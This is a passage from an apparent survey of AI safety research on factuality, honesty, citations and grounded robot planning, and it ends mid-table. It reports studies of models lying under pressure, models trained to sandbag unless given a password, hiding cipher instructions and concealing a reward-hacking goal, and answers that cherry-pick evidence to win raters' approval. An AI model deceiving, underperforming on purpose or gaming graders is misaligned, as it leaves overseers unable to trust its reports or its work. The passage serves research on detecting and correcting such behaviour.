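The chat models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept the 48 tests that ranked models reliably. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, but not the strongest of late 2026. They classed TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge, along with MMLU and a medical exam.

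Desai and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could predict each AI model's answers to individual questions better if it assumed a separate ability for each test than if it assumed one shared ability. For pairs of knowledge tests, assuming separate abilities improved prediction by an average of only 0.002 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1. So newer data also suggest that TruthfulQA mostly measures what other knowledge tests measure. More capable models still scored worse on a group of tests for unsafe behavior, which includes sycophancy and weapons knowledge. Eight of nine main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the ninth was in the same direction. The study did not test calibration, so the evidence for the gap between the Brier score and the RMS error still comes from the older models.

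They also found that tests with the same answer format tend to rank models alike, even when the tests are meant to measure different things. This may explain some of the overlap between TruthfulQA and MMLU, because both studies used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. That version also removes the credit the original gave for "No comment". Desai and colleagues told models to reply with a single letter and marked refusals as wrong, so a model that declined to guess would have looked less truthful.

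### What a correlation across models leaves open

Models differ in size, training data and later training all at once, so a comparison across models cannot show what one change would do to one model. For example, a team could train a chatbot to stop repeating myths it can already identify as false, which would raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more capable. That improvement would be real despite the 81.2 percent correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability, but outsiders would need to see TruthfulQA and capability scores from before and after the training to distinguish it from ordinary progress. Similarly, a low correlation between a calibration measure and capability doesn't guarantee that every method of improving that measure leaves capability unchanged.

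The correlation also doesn't show how much a property is worth. Accuracy in medical advice may save lives even if it rises with every new model, and a test that scored models by tossing a coin would be useless despite a correlation near zero. A high correlation does suggest that the property will probably improve without help from safety researchers, and Ren and colleagues conclude that those researchers should work on problems that will persist as models grow. That argument is about where extra effort is needed, and it depends on companies continuing to build larger models.

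Small samples are another problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tests of agent safety. Among their first seven models, those that best recognized harmless behavior in records of agents' actions seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. *Safetywashing* uses more models, about two dozen. With that many, a correlation of 81.2 percent is too high to dismiss as chance, but one of 20.1 percent is hard to distinguish from zero.

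Wang, Han and colleagues also found that the choice of metric can determine whether a safety score correlates with capability, as it did for calibration. On one test, where models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for a metric that averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for one that counts correct verdicts on safe records alone.

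### Tests that reward guessing

Calibration may not improve by default, even if accuracy does. Users want to know when a chatbot is guessing, but most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Students who bluff in exams later learn outside school why admitting doubt is useful, but developers keep judging models by exam-style tests.

Suppose Model A always signals when it is unsure, and Model B is the same except that it always guesses. In this invented example, both can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and B's guesses on the rest are right one time in ten. A leaderboard that counts right answers would rank B higher, with 64 to A's 60, even though B also gave the user 36 false answers.

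With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, A would still score 60 and B would fall to 28. A guess with probability *p* of being right would add *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing would improve the average score only when *p* is above one half. A three-point penalty would raise that threshold to three quarters. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores its main tests in a similar way. They think adding a few special tests for hallucination won't be enough, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh them.

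The link they prove between a model's false output and its errors as a judge of statements also has an exact form. They turn the language model itself into the judge. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The judge then faces a mixture that is half valid statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. They prove that:

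rate of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

If the judge accepts many errors, the model must be producing them fairly often. If it rejects many valid statements, the model gives those statements too little probability, and the missing probability must go mostly to errors, which far outnumber valid statements. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny.

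The last term, *δ*, measures how far off the model's combined probability is for the statements the judge accepts. It is normally small after the initial training, because that training fits the model's probabilities to the text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Calibration in that paper concerns the probabilities of pieces of text, and has little to do with whether a chatbot tells its user "I'm about 60 percent sure".

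Despite this result, hallucination is avoidable in a finished product. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, though it would predict text very badly. A company that makes its model say "I don't know" more often may lose points on the usual tests, so calibration is a better candidate for safety funding than accuracy, at least until the tests change.

### Lying under pressure

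To measure honesty, researchers need to know what a model holds to be true, which TruthfulQA does not show. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark for this purpose in 2025. It has 1,500 examples written with human help, 500 kept private so developers can't train on them. Each example combines a statement whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent, with neutral questions and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to lie.

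The researchers asked the model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They then gave the model the pressure prompt and used a second language model to identify the claim in each response. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and the belief counts as accurate if it matches the facts. In 150 cases labelled by hand, the automatic verdict matched the human label 86.4 percent of the time.

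In the main comparison, no model was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent, and evasions made up much of the rest. When GPT-4o could later drop its role and say whether it had lied, its answer matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6 percent of the time.

The negative correlation between training compute and honesty may partly reflect how MASK scores responses. MASK counts a response as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief, and small models have consistent beliefs less often, so fewer of their responses can count as lies.

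The pressure prompts also mix different kinds of dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types, including denying a fact given in private instructions, sticking to an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics and writing disinformation on request. A model that writes disinformation for a user deceives other people, not the user, which is closer to misuse. Overseers who hope to ask an AI about its plans need to know whether it would lie to them, and only some of the examples test anything like that.

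Simple remedies helped a little. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points and of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. Training the models to make their internal activity more like it is when they are told to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

### Training for honesty alone

Experiments on single models can show what correlations across models cannot. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried various methods on versions of Claude in five situations where the model tends to lie. One situation used MASK. In another, Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful, such as stealing a neighbor's Wi-Fi password, but answered the same questions correctly when the user showed no bad intent.

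In the other three, the researchers had trained the model to hide something. One model solved mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Another obeyed instructions written in a simple cipher but denied knowing about them. The last had the goal of exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, but denied having this goal.

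The researchers did not use any examples of honest or dishonest answers from these situations, because in the cases that matter most nobody can check what the AI says. The best method was to train the model on unrelated examples in which a user encourages deception and the model responds honestly. This raised the average rate of honest responses from 27 to 52 percent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent.

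The training data had nothing to do with the questions, so new knowledge can't explain the gain. The model that obeyed the cipher could read it, and after honesty training its answers acknowledged this more often. The mathematics case is less clear, because a model without the password may not detect that its solutions are wrong. But when the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it called wrong solutions mistaken 77 percent of the time and correct ones mistaken 40 percent of the time.

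Detecting lies proved harder to improve. Simply asking the model whether its own statements were true already scored 0.82. This score is the chance that a method rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest response, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking an honesty-trained version of the model raised the score to 0.88. More elaborate methods, such as reading the model's internal activity for signs of falsehood, did worse than plain prompting and training.

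Wang, Treutlein and colleagues are unsure whether the methods are strong enough for practical use, and a model that is still dishonest about a third of the time can't be relied on to tell the truth. But their result is the clearest evidence so far that factuality research can improve honesty without teaching a model anything new about the subject. A more honest model could be valuable even if it were worse at ordinary tasks, because a developer could sell the original and use the honest copy to audit it.

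The Wi-Fi password case also shows that honesty can conflict with other safety goals. The researchers prevented the model from refusing by starting its reply for it, so it could only help the thief or give a wrong answer. They take no position on which is better, but argue that developers should at least be able to detect the lie.

### When accuracy weakens refusals

Models usually avoid that dilemma by refusing. A refusal contains no false statement, so in principle a model can refuse and still be truthful. But Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) report in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some methods for making models more factual also make them refuse less.

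They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They first trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, and used it to find a direction in the model's internal activity that leads toward hallucination. Then they pushed the model in the opposite direction with increasing strength. The table shows its accuracy on TruthfulQA questions held back from training, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject.

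| Strength of the push toward truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A weak push had little effect on accuracy or on the model's ability to refuse. A strong push nearly doubled accuracy, though it remained low, and almost eliminated the model's ability to refuse. Two existing methods for editing a model's internal activity to make it more truthful also increased the number of unsafe answers.

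Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. They switched off the heads one at a time to see which ones made wrong answers or refusals more likely. Many did both, so turning them down reduced hallucinations and refusals together. When they disabled the 20 heads with the greatest overlap, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

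They then trained the model on harmless common-sense questions. Training the whole model raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.77 to 9.23 percent on AdvBench and from 0.32 to 9.90 percent on StrongReject. Training only a small add-on raised the shares to 2.88 and 0.96 percent, respectively.

Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity of the overlapping heads into simpler features. They pick out the features linked to refusal and protect them during training. If *g* is the change that a training step would make, and Π(*g*) is the part of it that would alter refusal, the model receives only the rest:

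*g*⊥ = *g* − Π(*g*)

With this method, unsafe answers fell to 0.58 percent on AdvBench and zero on StrongReject. Average accuracy on the common-sense and language tests was 75.09 percent, compared with 67.15 before training and 76.37 with the lighter method. The protection also held up fairly well when a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. In that case, unsafe answers on AdvBench reached 4.04 percent with the remedy, compared with 85.96 percent after ordinary training.

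The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the title suggests. The large effects come from editing a model's internal activity, which is not how companies usually make chatbots more accurate. The training experiments used common-sense questions and didn't improve the model's TruthfulQA score, which fell from 34.8 percent to 34.6 with ordinary training and 33.2 with the lighter method. They show that harmless training can weaken refusals, but they don't show that a gain in factual accuracy caused the loss. Larger models may also store the two behaviors more separately. Until someone tests that, a team that makes a model more factual should check its refusals before and after. This takes far less work than the remedy, which requires training a separate network to find the features worth protecting.

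## Answers with sources: whether citations help people check AI

If a chatbot claims that grapefruit juice makes a certain drug dangerous, a rater with no medical training can't easily check the claim, because they would have to find the research and weigh it. If the chatbot quotes a passage from a drug regulator's website, the rater only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim and whether the regulator is reliable.

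The safety argument specific to citations is that they may help the people who rate chatbots' answers recognise false ones. Developers train chatbots partly on these ratings, so a false answer that raters can't recognise may earn a good rating, and the model then learns to give more like it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for ways of supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided. Jacob Hilton, interviewed for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, put WebGPT in this category.

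In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) expected raters to make fewer mistakes when answers included references, because it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. They also expected raters to agree more often, because researchers can write clear instructions for judging support.

### How WebGPT learned to search and cite

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only web browser. At each step it received a written summary of the question, its past actions and the part of the page it had reached. It had no memory beyond this summary. It replied with one command, which could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop browsing. Whenever it quoted a passage, the browser saved the text with the page's title and web domain. The model gave an answer only if it had saved at least one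 passage. After browsing, it received the question again with the saved passages and wrote its answer from them.

GPT-3 couldn't use these commands at first, so contractors demonstrated them by answering questions in the same browser. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then trained the model to imitate these demonstrations.

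Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it imitated, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons. In each one, a contractor read two answers to the same question, usually both by models, and decided which was better. The full procedure was to rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well they supported each claim, and then give an overall verdict. Contractors counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not have to do their own research, but a comparison still took about 10 minutes on average.

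About 16,000 of the comparisons went into training a reward model, a second model that predicts people's verdicts. It gives every answer a score. If *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's, then:

probability that people prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer the first is 50 percent, and it rises to 73 percent if the first scores one point higher. To answer a new question, the best version of WebGPT browsed and wrote an answer 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. This method, called best-of-64 sampling, used the contractors' earlier judgments to choose among answers that no person had read.

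### Better answers and better supervision

Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 75 percent of its answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, compared with 21 percent for the best model in the original TruthfulQA study. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, so its scores did not come from avoiding questions. GPT-3, with one set of instructions, answered "I have no comment" to 49 percent of them.

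Much of this was a gain in skill. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all references and hired new raters, so easier checking can't explain the 69 percent. A version of GPT-3 trained to answer trivia questions also improved, from 58.7 percent right by itself to 69.5 percent when it could read WebGPT's output.

The gain in supervision is harder to see in the scores. The best evidence is that the model beat its human demonstrators when both gave references. A model that only imitated people would not normally beat them, so the contractors' verdicts probably taught it something more. Best-of-64 answers also beat single answers from the imitation-trained model 68 percent of the time, but part of that gain could come from having 64 chances to find a useful page.

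WebGPT showed that people can train a model by judging answers with references, but Nakano and colleagues did not measure how much the references improved those judgments. Contractors agreed with one another on 73 percent of comparisons and with the researchers on 74 percent, but there is no matching figure for raters who saw the same answers without references.

### Groundedness and safety in LaMDA

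LaMDA, a Google project from the same period, measured groundedness and safety separately (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built conversational models of three sizes, the largest with 137 billion parameters. They defined groundedness as the share of responses making claims about the outside world that authoritative sources could support. Their safety score measured whether responses avoided problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias.

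Among models trained only to continue text, larger ones were more grounded, perhaps because they could memorise more uncommon facts, but their safety scores were barely better. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected the small gain in safety, because training a model to continue text does not favour the safe examples in that text over the unsafe ones.

The model became safer only after training aimed at safety. Workers held 8,000 conversations with it, sometimes deliberately trying to provoke bad responses. Other workers labelled its responses, and the model learned to predict these labels. The system discarded draft responses predicted to be unsafe.

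To improve groundedness, the researchers taught the model to look up its own claims. In one conversation, the model first drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though Miró was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched for both names, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a fact about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement and a link to the source page.

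After all the training, 73.2 percent of the largest model's responses that made claims about the world were grounded. Thoppilan and colleagues also report 65 percent "citation accuracy", but this measures only whether the model gave a web address where one was needed, not whether the page supported the claim.

The results suggest that groundedness improves somewhat with model size anyway, and that it doesn't replace safety training, since a response can cite an excellent source and still give dangerous advice.

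### Evidence chosen to convince

Contractors rewarded WebGPT for answers that looked well supported, but such answers can still be false. Suppose nine studies find that a supplement does nothing and one finds a benefit. A model could quote only the favorable study, and a rater who read the quotation would correctly mark the claim as supported. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards such selection, and they expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in a debate.

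They saw early signs of the problem in questions with a false premise. For each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question. One affirming question was "When did the Chinese invent fortune cookies?" The affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than the other two kinds, though 60 questions were too few to be sure. The models' answers still contradicted the false beliefs more often than they supported them.

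Bad sources caused other errors. For example, when asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

The third limit is that users may rely too much on answers with citations, as Nakano and colleagues feared they would with WebGPT. People often do this with automated systems, and WebGPT's citations made all its answers look more authoritative, including the wrong ones. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but if citations make people trust the remaining errors more, they could cancel out part of that benefit.

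### Whether today's citations support their claims

The links in chatbots' answers mostly work. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people, and ran further tests on the companies' models. Only 1 to 2 percent of the cited web addresses were invented.

They then split responses into individual claims and used other models to check each claim against the pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. Many other claims had support elsewhere in the response's list of sources. On three of the platforms, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported by pages that the system had found but not cited, so readers could not trace them. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any page the search returned. These claims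 were also the least accurate, which makes a missing source a useful warning. In ChatGPT's responses, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

Long research reports have a similar weakness. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on difficult questions. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases.

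More searching made the citations less reliable. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79 percent when it could use its tools only twice to 17 percent when it could use them up to 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

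Other measurements are more favorable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level research tasks. Citation accuracy in those results ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. An older audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), found citation accuracy of 40 to 68 percent for three AI search engines.

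| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Claims supported by the citation right after them | 30–46% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations in reports by leading models that support their claims | 39–77% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Accurate citations in AI search engines | 40–68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Citations that support their claims | 78–94% |

These percentages don't all have the same denominator. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and cites sources for five, and four of those sources support their claims. Then 80 percent of its citations are correct, but only 40 percent of its claims have a supporting citation. A developer can raise the first figure by citing less, which does not help a reader who wants to check the whole answer.

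Scores also depend on how citations are judged. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench but reported much lower scores. They tested different models, and they also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. A language model made the judgments, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of them. The low scores may therefore overstate the problem, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. But even a score of 94 percent means about one citation in 17 fails, and readers can't tell which one without opening the cited pages.

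A cited source can also support a claim and still be the wrong source for the question. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that most tests compare the answer with the source without checking whether the source suits the question. A vitamin seller's website may support every sentence of an answer about vitamins, but someone deciding whether to take them needs a more independent source.

### What citations do to trust

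Citations can't help readers catch errors if citations mainly make readers less careful. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults, saw the same AI search results with or without reference links. The links increased trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. They also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the effect.

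In a smaller study, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

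Participants moved their mouse over a citation to see its address in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10 percent. When they did this and the citation was random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so checking removed the unearned trust. However, people may have checked mainly the answers they already doubted.

Even people asked to judge accuracy often skip the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the larger studies.

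The main evidence on the other side comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that participants in that study opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and that the researchers had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information, so a wrong answer came with a page that could show it was wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that people who checked sources became better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but still relied on some wrong ones.

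The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Links raise trust whether or not they deserve it, but good links also let readers correct errors. Readers could catch many of the bad citations that Onweller and colleagues found, because the cited page doesn't support the claim. Errors are much harder to catch when the source seems to support them.

### Doctors and misleading support

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

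The AI's answers were more often correct when a source appeared to support them. Three physicians judged the sources for 192 of the questions. The AI was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the physicians thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a source that seemed to support them. Rejecting every answer without apparent support would have caught the other 13 errors, but it would also have rejected 25 correct answers.

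The physicians' own decisions followed the same signal:

| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | A source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The second row has few cases, and the study didn't assign support at random, so physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, so we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations. Still, the study shows how expert checking can fail. The physicians had to judge every source, which ordinary users rarely do, yet they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to favor the AI's error.

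### When citations improve oversight

The first condition is that a person or program checks the citations. If readers checked a random tenth of answers, about the rate that Ding and colleagues observed, and each check caught errors as often as the physicians' judgments of support did, readers would find about 5 percent of all errors. A program that checked every answer and caught errors at the same rate would find 54 percent. This calculation combines two very different studies, and doubtful readers choose which answers to check better than they would at random. But it suggests that citations will do more for oversight if developers check them automatically before a reader sees the answer.

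Paid raters are also better placed than users to check citations. WebGPT's contractors spent about 10 minutes on a comparison, and their verdicts affected every later answer. Citations are therefore more promising as a training aid than as a check for users. But training on raters' verdicts also rewards the model more strongly for picking convincing evidence, so raters need to see some of the evidence it left out. A developer can give them the full search record, including the uncited pages that Amani and colleagues found behind many claims.

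Users need to be able to check answers quickly. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. It also reviews experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance. However, these measures often slowed users down and did not reliably help them judge when to trust the system.

Finally, the evidence must be independent of the system that cites it. It would not be independent if an agent with web access could edit the pages it quotes. Independent evidence is also hard to find for some of the questions that matter most to safety researchers. A cited record can help an overseer check an agent's factual assumptions, such as whether a power line needs maintenance, but there may be no outside source for what the agent intends to do next.

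## Plans tied to an environment: whether feasible actions are safer actions

An agent needs a plan it can carry out in its environment, as well as correct facts and good sources. If someone spills a drink, a language model may sensibly suggest using a vacuum cleaner, but that doesn't help a robot in a kitchen without one.

An action is feasible if the agent can carry it out from the current state of its surroundings, and permitted if the people responsible for the agent would allow it. A robot may be able to put a metal bowl in a microwave even if those people wouldn't allow it, so a method that finds feasible actions may find some that aren't permitted.

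### How SayCan chooses an action

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early and influential method for grounding plans that Google used to control a kitchen robot. The robot had one arm, a wheeled base and a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge".

When a user gives an instruction, a language model estimates how likely each skill on the list is to be a useful next step, and it can't propose anything else. A separate model, called a value function, estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. Ahn and colleagues trained value functions by trial and error, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't. For some skills they used simpler rules. For example, they assumed that putting an object down would always succeed.

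SayCan then multiplies the two estimates. If *i* is the instruction, *s* the current state, *k* the skill and *c* the event that the robot completes it, then:

score of *k* = *p*(*k* is a useful next step | *i*) × *p*(*c* | *s*, *k*)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score. SayCan adds that skill to the list of steps taken and scores all the skills again, until "done" scores highest. For the spilled drink, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user.

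Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84 percent of the plans correct, compared with 67 percent when the system ignored the success estimates. The difference was largest for 11 tasks that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can it had to move. On those tasks, 64 percent of the plans were correct with the estimates and 18 percent without them. The robot completed 74 percent of all the tasks in the mock kitchen and 60 percent in a real one.

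### A feasible action that nobody should take

Suppose a user asks such a robot to warm some soup that is in a metal bowl. The robot can't reliably turn the stove knobs, but it is good at using the microwave. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the soup on the stove | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
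| Pour the soup into a ceramic bowl | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Suppose a robot running SayCan is asked to heat some soup, which is in a metal bowl. Using the language model alone, the robot would choose the stove, probably fail, and leave the soup cold. With the value function's success estimates included, it puts the bowl in the microwave and may start a fire. SayCan's score has no term for whether an action is permitted. A language model could give a dangerous skill a low usefulness score, but SayCan's language model receives only the instruction and the earlier steps, which don't indicate that the bowl is metal. The value function uses the camera image, but its training rewarded only completion.

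The success estimate filters out a harmful action only if the harm also makes the action fail. For instance, it would make the robot less likely to lift a pan it is likely to drop.

A developer could add a third factor, equal to 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. The microwave would then score 0, and the robot would reach for the ceramic bowl. A softer penalty might not be enough. A factor of 0.6, for example, would give the microwave a score of 0.162, still slightly above the bowl's 0.16. Ahn and colleagues suggest that other kinds of grounding could be included in the score in the same way, but someone would first have to decide what is permitted and teach the system to recognise it.

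The researchers did take one such precaution outside the score. People reviewed recordings of the robot and marked those in which it collided with its surroundings, and the researchers left these out when training it to imitate successful movements. This affected how the arm moved but did not add a safety term to the choice of skill.

### Inferring what is feasible

SayCan's designers gave it a list of skills and a way to estimate each skill's chance of success. In *GroundAct*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised to include newer models, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work out for themselves what is feasible. In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a coffee stain and a 50 kg spool of cable. The agent has to infer from a description of its surroundings that the stain requires a cloth and that the spool is too heavy to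 lift alone, because the instruction mentions neither.

The researchers tested fifteen models in a text simulation, so errors in visual perception could not explain the failures. They also trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 20,346 examples of good actions taken from a larger model's successful runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by this model and by ten larger ones that the researchers class as frontier models, meaning roughly the most advanced.

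| Kind of task | Ten frontier models | Qwen2.5-3B before training | Qwen2.5-3B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a direct command | 85.2–96.6 | 0.6 | 76.3 |
| Find and use a tool | 73.4–89.9 | 1.8 | 45.0 |
| Compare properties, such as weight | 41.9–77.8 | 0.6 | 33.5 |
| Combine tools and comparisons | 54.1–79.4 | 2.9 | 36.5 |
| Work together when told to | 85.0–93.0 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| Notice that a task needs two agents | 77.5–92.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
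| Combine tools and teamwork | 32.0–53.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Training taught the small model to follow commands and find tools, but hardly improved its ability to notice that a task was too much for one agent. That ability matters for safety because an agent that doesn't recognise its limits may damage things or hurt someone. Copying successful actions may not teach an agent when to ask for help, although a larger model might have learned more from the same examples.

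A complete map of the environment raised Qwen2.5-72B's success with tools from 56.4 to 84.0 percent, because it no longer had to search for them. But its success at noticing when it needed a partner fell from 65.4 to 42.5 percent. Wang, Li and colleagues think irrelevant details made it harder for the model to pick out the fact that mattered.

Feedback can also fail to correct a plan. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B controlled two agents that could each carry 9 kg and had to move a 100 kg machine. One agent tried to lift it and received an error message that gave its limit and the machine's weight. It tried again and got the same message, and the model later declared the task done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task by having the agents lift the machine together. The simulator allowed this even though their combined limit was only 18 kg, so an action that is feasible in the test can be dangerous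 with real robots.

Wang, Li and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they caused harm. A model that learns to recruit a partner to help with a heavy load can use that skill to block a fire exit as well as to clear one.

### Recognising hazards and avoiding them

*CAPSafe*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures harm directly. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) at Toshiba gave nine language models written descriptions of households, with details such as whether a burner was hot, a plate was dirty or a spoon was metal. The descriptions included everything a model needed to spot the hazards, so missing information about the surroundings can't explain unsafe plans.

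In one part of the test, models classified single actions, such as wiping a stove burner with a cloth, as safe or unsafe. The test set had 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2 percent of the unsafe actions but also labelled 22.7 percent of the safe ones unsafe. Qwen3-32B had the highest overall accuracy, at 92.6 percent. The weakest model, Mistral-7B, identified only 63.4 percent of the unsafe actions.

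In the other part, models planned 243 longer tasks, such as making breakfast or boiling a potato. The homes contained an average of 12 potential hazards, and every task had at least one safe solution. A simulator carried out each plan, checking for hazards before every action and at the end.

At first, the researchers gave the models example plans from hazard-free homes and did not mention safety. They then added general written guidelines, such as not placing things where they could catch fire. They also tried examples of plans that avoided hazards. Finally, they asked the models to review and correct their own plans. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent.

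| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Tasks completed, safety not mentioned | Completed safely, safety not mentioned | Completed safely, with guidelines | Completed safely, with guidelines and safe examples | Completed safely, with self-review as well |
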